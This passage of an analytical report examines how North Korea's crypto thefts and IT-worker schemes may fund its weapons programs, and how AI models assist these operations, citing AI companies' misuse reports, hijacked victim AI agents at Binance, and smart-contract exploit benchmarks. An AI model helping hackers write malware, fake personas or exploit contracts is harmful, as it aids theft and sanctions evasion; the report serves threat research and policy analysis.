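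Sanctions records and intelligence give limited evidence of what the money bought. The Treasury Department said in 2023 that Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean banker, had received tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency since September 2021, some of it IT workers' pay. MSMT says that a Chinese associate of his in the United Arab Emirates turned several million dollars into cash, which then paid for goods and services probably meant for North Korea or its proxies. It does not say that any of them were weapon parts.

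Two companies employ programmers and also buy supplies for the weapons programs. Staff of Ryugyong Technology Company had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and shipping lists for precision bearings, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks the IT team's pay "likely partially funded" the company's purchases. Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company, a front for the department that oversees missile production, sent IT workers abroad and also bought supplies for the nuclear program, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs*.

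Prosecutors sometimes go beyond this evidence. When Didenko was sentenced, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said the workers' pay "goes directly to munitions programs in North Korea". In an earlier announcement, the Justice Department said more cautiously that the money funds weapons "and other priorities". Didenko pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and identity theft, and neither charge required prosecutors to prove what North Korea bought with the money.

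## Whether the money adds to the weapons programs

Whether the thefts add to the weapons programs depends on what North Korea would have gone without if they had failed. Even a complete record of its purchases would not show this. Suppose a purchasing agent paid for missile parts with cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit. If the government would otherwise have bought the same parts with yuan from coal sales, the theft added only what the government then did with the yuan. Stolen money that pays only for rice can also help the weapons programs if it frees other money for them. Economists call this *fungibility*: money from one source can replace money from another, so nobody can tie a given expense to a single source.

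### What North Korea would have gone without

If Kim Jong Un pays for weapons before anything else, a failed theft reduces spending on lower priorities, such as apartment blocks or imported cars. There is good evidence that weapons are near the top of his priorities. North Korea carried out a record of around ninety missile tests in 2022, while its borders were closed and its economy was in trouble, according to Snyder's *Missiles and Macroeconomy Mark North Korea's 2022 Troubles*. One day's launches that November cost more than $70 million, about what the country had spent on Chinese rice in 2019, according to experts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea's missile splurge cost $70 million* (2022). In September 2025, Kim told officials to use all resources to sharpen the "nuclear shield and sword", according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2025).

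Evidence that North Korea puts weapons ahead of other spending weakens the claim that theft adds to the weapons programs, though people often cite it to show that stolen money must go to them. The more firmly weapons come first, the less their funding depends on additional income.

The weapons programs have no fixed price, so a richer government can plan a bigger arsenal. The programs may also be short of foreign currency in particular. Suppose a missile costs $5 million, of which (to use made-up shares) $4 million is labor and steel that the state pays for in won and $1 million is imported parts. If the factory is idle only because it lacks the parts, $1 million of stolen money yields a whole missile. Comparing the theft with the budget would understate this effect, because $1 million is only a fifth of the missile's cost.

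Some evidence points to a shortage of foreign currency. North Korea buys more than 900 kinds of product from China and only about 150 from Russia, according to a Korea Development Institute study reported by Stars and Stripes (2024), and it cannot pay Chinese sellers with Russian oil. The Korea Economic Institute's *Power on Parade but Crisis at Home as North Korea's Economy Wavers* (2025) describes chronic trade deficits, foreign currency leaking into private hands and a won that had reportedly lost more than half its value in a year. A shortage of dollars would make the won fall, but so would printing too much of it.

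North Korea's missile sales to Russia suggest that it is not severely short of foreign parts. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Russia and North Korea* estimates that North Korea sold up to 248 short-range ballistic missiles. A government that could not get enough foreign parts for its own missiles would probably not have exported so many. Parts for intercontinental missiles and uranium enrichment are more specialized and may be scarcer, but the obstacle could just as well be a lack of sellers as a lack of money.

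Recent spending suggests that some of North Korea's extra money is going to nuclear weapons and a good deal is going elsewhere. Kim has more foreign currency than ever before, and according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea made $22 billion arming Russia* (2026), he has put the windfall into a nuclear buildup that could eventually rival France's arsenal. But *North Korea's sanctions-busting economy books a $22bn windfall* (Aris, 2026) also describes a housing boom in Pyongyang and an order for two 5,000-tonne destroyers a year for five years.

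The hackers' own agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, may also take a share. According to Aris, former North Korean officials say that the intelligence services are cut off from international banks and fund themselves largely through cryptocurrency theft. Money the Bureau spends on itself helps the weapons programs only if the government then gives the Bureau less.

### What the weapons programs cost

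Outsiders have to estimate North Korea's weapons budget from proxies. The best-known yearly figure comes from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which estimates in *Premeditated* (2026) that North Korea spent $656 million on nuclear weapons in 2025. ICAN multiplies three numbers:

1. North Korea's national income, which South Korea put at 44.4 trillion South Korean won for 2024.
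2. The share that goes to the military, 35%, which ICAN takes from a South Korean think tank's estimate in 2009.
3. The share of military spending that goes to the nuclear program, 6%, which the disarmament group Global Zero estimated in 2011.

The result is 932 billion won, or $656 million. (ICAN prints the military total as 1.55 trillion won, a slip for 15.5 trillion that does not affect the answer.)

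Both percentages are at least fourteen years old and predate most of the country's nuclear tests. The 6% affects the estimate most. ICAN's figures for the other eight nuclear-armed states run from 3% of military spending in India and Israel to 14% in the United Kingdom, and applying that range to North Korea would give between about $330 million and $1.5 billion. Estimates of the economy's size also differ. The UN put North Korea's 2024 gross domestic product (GDP) at $17.2 billion and South Korea's central bank put it at about $25.3 billion, according to Kyiv Post's *North Korea Made Billions Arming Russia for the Ukraine War, Report Says*. Using the UN's figure would cut ICAN's estimate by about a third.

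ICAN's method also cannot show whether stolen money increased nuclear spending. It uses fixed percentages, so its estimate rises only when estimated national income rises or exchange rates move. Its 2025 figure would have been the same even if Kim had spent all the money stolen from Bybit on warheads.

Estimates of missile costs start from unit prices. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean state think tank, estimated that North Korea spent $400 million to $650 million on missile tests in the first months of 2022, according to The Independent's *North Korea likely spent $650m on flurry of missile launches this year* (2022). South China Morning Post's *North Korea's record missile flurry* (2022) counts 33 missiles, at up to $30 million for an intercontinental missile and $5 million for a short-range one.

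KIDA's prices for individual missiles don't easily add up to its upper figure. Daum's *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles* applies those prices to a longer list of launches: $240 million for eight intercontinental missiles, $75 million for five intermediate-range ones and $250 million for 50 short-range ones, a total of $565 million. Even if all thirteen longer-range missiles had been among the 33, the 33 would have cost about $415 million. KIDA's upper figure must include something besides the missiles or be based on higher prices.

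Other estimates vary just as much. The East Asian Institute (2023) in Singapore put the cost of the 2022 launches at $1 billion. Some experts told Kim and Kim of the Associated Press that a launch cost $2 million to $10 million. Others said nobody could estimate it, because free labor and possible secret help from China and Russia probably make North Korean weapons much cheaper than other countries'. ICAN's figure of $45 million per intercontinental missile, which it attributes to a military intelligence source, looks like a conversion error. ICAN treats the source's 41 billion won as North Korean currency, but the same source's price for a short-range missile comes to $5 million only if the won are South Korean. At the South Korean rate, the intercontinental missile costs about $30 million, the same as KIDA's price.

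Adding ICAN's figure to the two estimates for launches in 2022 gives a rough total of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year. This total may count some missiles twice, and it leaves out missiles built for storage. Much of the total is for work that the state pays for in won.

Even so, the total can be used to check the unnamed government's claim that cyber activity funds 40% of the programs. Forty percent of that range is about $490 million to $660 million. If launderers and losses took a fifth of the $750 million stolen in 2023, North Korea had $600 million left. It would have had to spend more than four-fifths of that on weapons to reach the lower figure, and it could not have reached the higher one from theft alone. If a quarter to three-quarters of the $600 million went to weapons, theft covered between 9% and 37% of the cost. The 40% is possible, especially if the government also counted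 IT workers' pay, but it is near the top of the range consistent with these numbers.

ICAN's percentages also give a rough lower bound on how much a large theft adds to the nuclear program. ICAN assumes that 35% of North Korea's income goes to the military and 6% of that, or about 2% of the total, goes to nuclear weapons. If North Korea spent new income in the same proportions, the $2.3 billion that might be left from Binance would add about $48 million to the nuclear program. The true figure is probably much higher, because national income is mostly food and goods that people consume at home, while Kim can spend stolen money however he likes.

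### Income from Russia

North Korea now has another large source of money besides theft. Bloomberg Economics estimated in August 2026 that the country earned up to $22 billion in foreign income from 2022 to 2025, nearly four times as much as in the previous four years. Its analysts used trade statistics, intelligence and satellite images.

The $22 billion is an estimate of North Korea's total foreign income, although Euromaidan Press' headline attributes all of it to arming Russia and Lee describes it as income from supporting the war. Nasha Niva's *North Korea earned tens of billions of dollars from Russia's war* (2026) attributes just over $14 billion to Russia, including $9.12 billion for artillery shells, $2.38 billion for heavy artillery, $1.27 billion for ballistic missiles and $849 million for soldiers. The remaining $8 billion covers trade with China, workers abroad, IT services,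 cybercrime and other exports, with no separate figure for coal. *North Korea obtained up to $22 billion circumventing sanctions* also gives $14 billion for Russia.

South Korean researchers have made rival estimates of the Russian part:

| Source | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Olena Guseinova, 2024 | Up to $5.5 billion | The war up to 2024 |
| Olena Guseinova, 2025 | $5.6 billion to $9.8 billion | Since 2023 |
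| Lim Soo-ho, Institute for National Security Strategy | $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion | August 2023 to December 2025 |
| KIDA | $20 billion | July 2023 to March 2025 |
| Bloomberg Economics | Just over $14 billion | 2022 to 2025 |

Guseinova, a researcher at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul, published the lower figure in *Putin's Partner*, and The Korea Times (2025) reported her newer one. The figures from Lim Soo-ho and KIDA come from The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion*. Kyiv Post's range of $7 billion to $13.8 billion is probably Lim Soo-ho's estimate without the $620 million he attributes to the troops.

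Such estimates come from multiplying a count of weapons by a price, and both are guesses. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's summary of Guseinova's study gives 5.7 million to 6.7 million artillery shells. If Bloomberg Economics used a similar count, it priced each shell at roughly $1,400 to $1,600, and halving that price would take more than $4 billion off the total. Bloomberg's $1.27 billion for ballistic missiles comes to about $5 million each for 248 missiles, which is KIDA's estimate of what a short-range missile costs North Korea. The "income" may therefore include no profit, or the figure may simply repeat an older guess.

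A bigger problem is that the value of the weapons differs from what Russia paid. Defence Blog's *North Korea earned billions from Russia arms transfers* reports Lim Soo-ho's finding that verified payments make up only 4% to 19.6% of the estimated value, or about $580 million to $1.5 billion. Guseinova found that North Korea had received a similar sum, $1.2 billion, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea gave $9.8 bil in weapons to Russia* (2025).

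Lim Soo-ho thinks Russia has paid, or will pay, most of the rest in ways that satellites can't see. The Insider reports that military technology and precision components account for 80% to 96% of the compensation. But that range is inferred by subtracting the verified payments from the estimated value. Late payment, or a low price agreed between two governments with few other partners, would leave the same gap.

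The Asia Business Daily takes the opposite view, that Russia has paid without delay because North Korean soldiers cost it much less than conscripting its own citizens. That gives Russia a good reason to pay the soldiers' wages promptly, but it is weaker evidence that Russia has paid promptly for the shells, which make up most of the bill.

If Russia does pay in technology, the help reaches the weapons programs without passing through a budget, and the fungibility problem mostly disappears. Euromaidan Press reports that US Forces Korea said the transfers had let North Korea develop weapons faster. Security Council Report cites a South Korean official who said Russian technology may have contributed to the Hwasong-20, an intercontinental missile that North Korea first paraded in October 2025. North Korea could not easily buy that kind of help with stolen money, because hardly anyone else would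 sell it.

### Theft beside the other income

MSMT's figures for 2024 ($1.19 billion stolen, a third of about $3.6 billion in foreign currency) are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Economics' estimate, which averages $5.5 billion a year. The 2024 total should be above that average, since the first arms shipments reached Russia only in August 2023, according to Lim Soo-ho. Spreading the $14 billion over the 29 months from then to the end of 2025 gives $5.8 billion a year. With another $2 billion a year from other sources, the total for 2024 would be about $7.8 billion, and theft would be 15% of it.

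MSMT may have counted mainly money, while Bloomberg Economics counted the value of goods that Russia may have paid for in oil or technology. If so, MSMT's figure is a better measure of what North Korea could spend in China.

Bloomberg Economics' estimate of $8 billion for everything except Russia also looks low. Thefts from 2022 to 2025 came to about $4.9 billion gross, using $1 billion for 2022. That leaves $3.1 billion over four years, or less than $800 million a year, for all trade and labor. MSMT's lowest recent estimates for overseas laborers and IT workers add up to $800 million a year, without counting coal exports. Bloomberg Economics may have counted theft after losses or estimated wages more cautiously.

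Using net proceeds instead of the gross haul shrinks every comparison. For the 2024 thefts, the net column below excludes the unsellable PlayDapp tokens and assumes that laundering cost a fifth of the rest. For Binance, it uses the $2.3 billion that would remain if the thieves lost a third of the money the authorities had not reached. Both loss rates are illustrative.

| Comparison | Gross haul | Net proceeds |
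|---|---|---|
| 2024 thefts as a share of foreign currency, on MSMT's figures | 33% | 23% |
| 2024 thefts as a share of foreign currency, on Bloomberg Economics' figures | 15% | 10% |
| Binance theft as a share of 2025 GDP | 22% | 8% |
| Binance theft as a multiple of ICAN's nuclear estimate for 2025 | 9.7 | 3.5 |

The 22% of GDP figure comes from Lee and implies an economy of about $29 billion. Foreign currency earnings are a better comparison than GDP. GDP includes the food North Koreans grow and eat, which doesn't give Kim money to spend abroad. Net proceeds of $2.3 billion would be about two-fifths of the foreign currency that Bloomberg Economics estimates the country earned in an average recent year.

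### How much theft matters next to Russia

The case that theft is a main source of money for the weapons programs rests on how much it brings in, what the money can buy, and how long it can last. The thefts of 2024 and 2025 came to about $3.2 billion gross. Even if a third was lost, the remaining $2.1 billion is more than the highest estimate of verified Russian payments through 2025. North Korea converts the stolen coins into yuan, which it uses to buy the hundreds of Chinese products that Russia doesn't supply. The thefts can also continue after the war in Ukraine, when Russia will need fewer shells. Theft may already have supplied up to about a quarter of North Korea's foreign income before the war, when that income was far smaller and each dollar presumably mattered more.

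Those who think business with Russia has made theft secondary can point out that four years of theft, even before costs, come to about a third of the value Bloomberg Economics puts on that business. Russia can also supply fuel, air defenses and engineering knowledge under an official treaty, with no brokers to pay. If North Korea already gets what it most needs from Russia, another stolen billion is more likely to go to apartments and warships.

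Which view is right depends on what the weapons programs lack. For buying parts in China, theft probably mattered about as much as Russia's verified payments, and after Binance it may matter more. For missile design, Russia is by far the more valuable source if even a modest part of the suspected technology transfers took place. Neither view supports the 40% figure. Governments with intelligence on North Korean accounts may know things that public estimates miss, but nobody without that intelligence can confirm or refute the figure, because public estimates of the programs' cost alone differ by more than a factor of two.

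Extra income may also help the weapons programs even if none of it is spent on them. The sanctions are meant to make Kim choose between his arsenal and his economy, and money from any source makes that choice less painful. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that the Binance theft, together with ties to Russia and China, gives Kim fewer reasons to compromise on nuclear weapons. The Defense Post's *N. Korea Earns Billions From Russia-Linked Military Activities* reports a similar worry about the income from Russia. The effect on Kim's choices is very hard to measure because he was already refusing to give up his weapons before the largest thefts.

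### Whether launches follow thefts

If the amount of stolen money limited the pace of the weapons programs, launches or purchases should rise after a big theft. The public record shows little sign of this. Thefts and missile tests both reached records in 2022, but that year's surge in testing began in January, two months before the Axie Infinity theft. Testing slowed after the Bybit theft. The ballistic missile tests of 22 October 2025 were the first in five months, according to Security Council Report, although MSMT thinks the launderers had probably finished cashing out by September.

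Launch counts are weak evidence against a link between the thefts and the weapons programs, because they are a bad measure of spending. The timing of a test depends on when the design is ready and on the political effect the government wants. The October 2025 tests, for example, came three days before President Trump was due in Asia. Parts that North Korea bought in the summer of 2025 might not fly until 2027.

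A statistical test would need to allow for that delay. There are only nine full years of theft totals, from 2017 to 2025, and a few huge thefts dominate them. The closed border and then the war in Ukraine also changed North Korea's income during those years. With so few data points and a free choice of delay, an analyst could probably find a correlation whether or not the stolen money helped the weapons programs.

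Purchases would be a better measure than launches of whether the stolen money adds to the weapons programs. Aris reports that trade with China has reached its highest level since the toughest sanctions took effect, but customs statistics leave out smuggled goods, which are the ones that matter here. Monitors would need price and order records from the brokers and suppliers who deal with North Korean purchasing agents.

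The Binance theft offers an unusually good chance to test whether stolen money adds to the weapons programs. It could bring in more than a billion dollars over the coming months, probably without a similar jump in Russian payments. If procurement agents start ordering more machine tools or specialized electronics in 2027, or paying more for them, that would be the first good evidence that theft changes what the weapons programs can buy. If their orders stay the same while construction in Pyongyang increases, the money was probably funding Kim's lowest priorities.

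## How much AI helps these operations

Nobody has directly measured how much more North Korea's hackers and IT workers bring in with AI models than they would have with the tools they already had. AI companies and security researchers have described how North Koreans use models, and other researchers have given models hacking tasks and added up the money the models could have stolen. The evidence that AI helps is good for the IT workers but much weaker for the hackers who steal the most.

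### What an AI company can see

A company that runs an AI model over the internet can read users' conversations with it. Its investigators look for accounts that share internet addresses or other traces with known North Korean operations, then study what those users asked for. The conversations rarely show whether a theft succeeded, whether an employer paid, or whether the user could have managed without the model.

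An AI company also sees only its own customers. MSMT's October 2025 report describes North Korean use of both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese service, so a ban by one American company may not stop them. Reuters' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) says that Genians, a South Korean security firm, found that infrastructure it linked to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, contained software for running AI models locally. If hackers run a model on their own computers, AI companies can't monitor their use or ban their accounts.

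Some hackers use AI through other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys during break-ins and ran further attacks at their victims' expense. Published cases of hackers using AI are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent careless users.

### Getting and keeping a job

OpenAI said in its February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, that it had banned accounts that appeared to belong to the IT worker scheme. The account holders had used its models to write résumés, cover letters and job profiles for invented applicants, and to create other personas to act as their references. Once hired, they used the models to write code, message colleagues, and come up with excuses for avoiding video calls and working odd hours.

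Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) breaks down how suspected North Korean workers used its Claude models. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, other programming 29%, and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of the use looked like the work of someone who already had a job. In June 2025, Microsoft reported that North Korean workers were also using AI to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and experimenting with voice-changing software.

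Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without AI. The breakdown of their AI use isn't enough to establish that, because many competent programmers also ask AI models for help with code. The simulated prompts in the report are stronger evidence, since they include questions about how to use Outlook and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about a picnic. Someone who needs help with those things would probably have struggled to keep an American office job in 2020.

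Still, North Korean workers held such jobs long before AI models were good enough to help much. The team in Laos had started by 2016 and worked for one American company for eight years. IT workers also work in teams, so a weak programmer could have got help from a better one in the same room. In those cases the model saves the stronger worker's time, which is worth less than a new salary.

If AI had removed the need for years of training, as Anthropic argued, the number of workers should have grown. MSMT's estimate for early 2025 is lower than the Panel's for 2023, but both are too rough to rule out growth, and the best coding models came later. A better test would be how many jobs each worker holds, which employers and payment companies could estimate from shared devices and bank accounts.

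AI could also reduce this income. Much of the work that the suspected North Koreans did with Claude was routine web development, which employers can now give to a model directly. If companies hire fewer remote programmers for such work, those who depend on AI to do it will find it harder to get hired.

### Breaking in

The evidence on hacking is more scattered. OpenAI's February 2025 report also describes users with possible links to North Korean hacking groups who asked for help with code and researched intrusion tools and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Google reported that a group it calls UNC4899, which overlaps with TraderTraitor, had used Google's Gemini model to write code, research software flaws and improve its tools. This is the best public evidence that the hackers behind the largest thefts use commercial AI models. Google did not connect the work to any particular theft.

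Google also reported that CryptoCore, another North Korean group that targets cryptocurrency, had asked Gemini for Spanish-language work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings, messages a fake recruiter could use. The group had also asked for code to steal cryptocurrency and had used faked video of people in the industry to win victims' trust.

On 22 October 2024, hackers from a North Korean fake-interview campaign opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of them, and the hackers abandoned the others without entering a prompt. According to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites, the hackers went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims. They either did this without AI or found another model, so Claude would have helped them only to the extent that it was better than what they used instead.

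The newest reports show North Korean groups making AI part of their regular work. On the Kimsuky infrastructure, Genians found tools for building AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own), speech-to-text software and an AI coding assistant. It also found decoy investment reports that were apparently AI-generated. The company thinks the group is moving from using AI to write bait to using it to automate attacks. Reuters could not independently verify the findings, and having the tools doesn't show that the hackers used them in a successful attack.

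Kimsuky mainly steals information, so its setup may matter more for weapons designs than for money. One of the local tools searches documents and feeds the relevant passages to a model. A group with thousands of stolen engineering files could use it to find the few pages a missile designer wants, without sending any of them to a foreign company. This would ease an old problem in espionage, that agencies often steal more than anyone has time to read.

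In November 2026 Google described several intrusions at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the suspected North Korean hackers used their own AI tools to help deceive victims, and also misused AI coding assistants that the victims had already installed and trusted.

### The AI tool at Binance

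The Binance theft is a case of hackers misusing a victim's software. The AI tool involved was Binance's own, and Constantin's account of the company's report mentions no model that the hackers brought. An ordinary remote administration program with the same access might have worked just as well.

Companies' growing use of AI agents may still make theft easier. An agent that can read files and run programs on many machines gives a thief who controls one laptop a path to the others. This would raise North Korea's income even if its hackers had no AI of their own, and AI developers could not prevent it by refusing hackers' requests. The remedy is for companies to limit what their agents can do.

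Some coverage has gone further than the evidence. The headline of *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presents the use of AI as fact, while the summary presents it as what security experts believe. The article appeared the day before Binance published its incident report. TRM Labs was more careful in April 2026, when it wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Koreans were using AI tools (quoted in Lee), because a recent attack had required weeks of manipulating complicated blockchain software. Skilled people could also have done that without AI, as they had in earlier thefts.

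Kim (2026) reports in *North Korea's Hackers Supercharge Crypto Heists With AI Skills* that experts think AI helps TraderTraitor pick out valuable targets. Park Seong-su of the security firm Zscaler said AI had greatly lowered the barriers to such skills and made operations much faster. He may well be right, but the article gives no observed example. It also reports that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. If so, time is probably the group's scarcest resource, and a tool that saves time would help it a lot.

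### Evidence by task

| Task | What researchers have reported | Evidence of use | Evidence that it raised income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a remote job | Most of the suspected workers' use of Claude | Strong | Fair |
| Applying and interviewing | Résumés, references, practice answers | Strong | Fair |
| Writing bait and messages | Meeting excuses, fake investment reports | Fairly strong | Weak |
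| Writing code for attacks | Requests to ChatGPT and Gemini, tools on Kimsuky's infrastructure | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Finding software flaws | Research requests to Gemini | Limited | Very weak |
| Choosing targets | Experts' opinions | Weak | None |
| Laundering | Hardly anything public | Very weak | None |

Laundering the proceeds of a theft like Binance's takes thousands of transfers and many accounts, so it deserves more attention than it gets. Ordinary software can split payments without AI, but passing identity checks is harder to automate. In a case that doesn't involve North Korea, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose automated system opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity verification and stored them for later. A launderer could use such accounts to cash out small amounts.

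AI could also help North Korea buy parts for its weapons programs. The same report describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, write requests for quotes that hid the final customer, and work out how to route European goods around export controls. North Korean purchasing agents need to do much the same things. Help with these tasks would aid the weapons programs more directly than a theft, because it helps turn money into parts. It would also be hard for an AI company to spot, since each request in the Russian case looked like ordinary office work.

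### What other hackers have done

Attacks by other groups show what current models can do for a hacker, and North Koreans could presumably get similar help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September of that year. The group had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions.

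By 2026 people with far fewer resources were working in a similar way. The September 2026 report describes a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations, and a criminal who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. None of the report's hacking cases involves North Korea, perhaps because its hackers avoid Claude, hide better, or chose a different model after the failure of October 2024.

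Anthropic assesses how much AI helps an operation by asking whether it made the operation faster, larger or deeper. It found that AI cuts the cost and skill needed for an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once too small become worth attacking. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users no longer stand out by technical skill, but by how well they organize many AI-run steps into one operation.

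If AI reduces the work each attack takes, it should help North Korea's minor teams more than TraderTraitor. A minor team could target more companies with fewer specialists, while TraderTraitor would still be limited by the small number of very rich targets.

AI also helps with deception, but at least one large fraud still relied partly on people. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio hired people for live video calls because victims used the calls to check whether a match was real. The Binance hackers passed a similar check with their own video call. Faked video may now be good enough for a short call, but fooling a suspicious engineer through an hour of questions is harder.

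### Tests that put a price on hacking

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds coins and pays them out according to its code. If the code has a flaw, anyone who finds it may be able to empty the contract. Smart contracts are unusually good for testing how well AI models can hack, because the coins have a market price and so a successful attack has an exact value.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a test of ten AI models in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. They gave the models 405 smart contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, on a private copy of the blockchain where no real money could move. The models had to find the flaw in each contract and take the coins. Together they emptied 207 contracts, for a simulated $550 million at the prices on the day of each real theft.

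The models' training data could have included many of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves attacked after March 2025. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together succeeded on 19 of them, worth $4.6 million. Over the previous year, the amount that the best models could take from these recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months.

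In a further test, the researchers gave two models 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, and their attacks would have brought in $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in usage fees, so its profit would have been $218.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm followed in February 2026 with EVMbench, a test based on 120 serious flaws that professional auditors had found. Its results are scores instead of sums of money. On the part that requires draining a contract, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72%, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so both tests probably understate what hackers can do now.

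The sums are still tiny beside North Korea's largest thefts. The $4.6 million is less than a thousandth of the amount stolen from Binance. The contracts in the first test also had flaws that thieves had already exploited, and a real attacker has to work out which contracts are worth searching. More importantly, the thefts from Bybit and Binance depended on deceiving employees, and none of these tests measures how well AI can do that.

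The tests are more relevant to small thefts. The 19 recent contracts were worth about $240,000 each, which is about what North Korean IT workers took from SpaceCatch or MurALL in 2024. A team that once needed an insider for a theft of that size might now need only a model. But contract owners can run the same models before they publish their code, and so can other thieves. A flaw that costs a few thousand dollars to find will not stay available for long, and North Korea has no special advantage in finding it first. It does have an advantage in long deceptions, because it can pay people to target one company for months.

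### Whether AI explains the growth in theft

North Korea's thefts were already huge before AI models could help hackers much. The Axie Infinity theft, which reportedly began with a fake job offer, came in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Trained people, state protection and poorly defended companies explain the 2022 thefts. They could also explain the later ones, so AI may not be the main cause of North Korea's success.

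Most of the apparent jump in the 2026 total comes from one night. The table below subtracts each year's largest theft from the totals given by the monitoring bodies, governments and TRM Labs.

| Year | Gross haul | Largest theft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than $1 billion | Axie Infinity, more than $600 million | Roughly $400 million |
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | DMM, $308 million | About $880 million |
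| 2025 | More than $2 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | About $600 million |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | About $1 billion |

Without PlayDapp's unsellable tokens, the 2024 remainder falls to about $590 million, and the last column rises from about $400 million to $1 billion in four years. AI could have contributed to that rise, but $352 million of the 2026 remainder came from Bitget and $290 million from Drift. The other thefts that year brought in about $400 million at most, close to the $359 million from the 28 smaller thefts in 2024. If AI were already turning North Korea's minor teams into major ones, the total from smaller thefts should have grown much faster.

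The number of thefts may have risen more than their size. Chainalysis's average for 2026 implies about 40 attacks in ten months, while MSMT counted 31 in all of 2024. That pace is about 50% higher, which could be because AI lets more teams attempt more attacks. A simpler explanation could be that MSMT left out doubtful cases and Chainalysis may not have.

Coin prices distort all these sums. A theft of 10,000 ether is worth $20 million if ether is at $2,000 and $40 million if it is at $4,000, though it takes the same skill. Analysts could correct for this by valuing every year's stolen coins at one fixed set of prices. They could also count successful break-ins, or use the median theft, which a single record haul barely affects.

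Excluding the losses at Binance, TRM Labs' figures put North Korea's share of 2026 losses at about 44% instead of 85%, still far above its 7% share in 2020. Other thieves got access to the same AI models at about the same time, so AI explains this rise only if North Korean hackers use it better than their rivals do. They might well do so, since the state keeps thousands of them on salary, but North Korea's share might also be larger simply because it has more hackers.

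The case that AI has increased the number of capable operators is strongest for the IT workers, and it is plausible but unproven for the smaller hacking teams. The evidence shows that TraderTraitor uses AI, but it doesn't show a measurable effect on how much the group steals. The effect could still be large. As a made-up example, suppose AI raised the earnings of 2,000 IT workers from $10,000 to $12,000 a month each. That would add $48 million a year. If AI also raised the yearly chance of a theft the size of Bybit's by five percentage points, it would add an average of $73 million a year, and nobody could detect the change in a decade of data.

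Records from the hackers' side would be better evidence of how much AI helps than further theft totals. A seized computer or server could show which steps of an operation a model performed, how long they took and what the hackers did when it refused or failed. Investigators could then compare those steps with the same group's work in 2022. Genians' findings suggest that researchers can sometimes get such records, and the investigators now working on the Binance theft may have some too.

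## Whether AI risk scores should count weapons funding

AI developers publish safety policies that name the dangers they test for and set capability thresholds for each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers that had such policies in December 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold that counts government weapons funding from thefts committed with a model's help. Some of their definitions are broad enough to include it, but the accompanying tests would not detect it.

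### OpenAI's two policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guides the company's own decisions. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause harm on that scale: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

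Each ability has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards before release. At "Critical", it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches High for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

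OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons. It lists them as a research category, which it studies but does not yet score, because much of the expertise is classified and a builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. The definition of this category is still the part of the policy closest to North Korea's case. It includes an ability to "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without detection. Money can accelerate development, so the definition, read literally, could cover a model that helps hackers rob an exchange. But OpenAI's explanation covers only knowledge and materials, and the company evidently had a technical assistant in mind.

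Fraud has no category. OpenAI used to track persuasion but dropped that category in this version because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Tricking people now comes up only in a research category for models that carry out long operations on their own, where OpenAI mentions social engineering as one of the steps.

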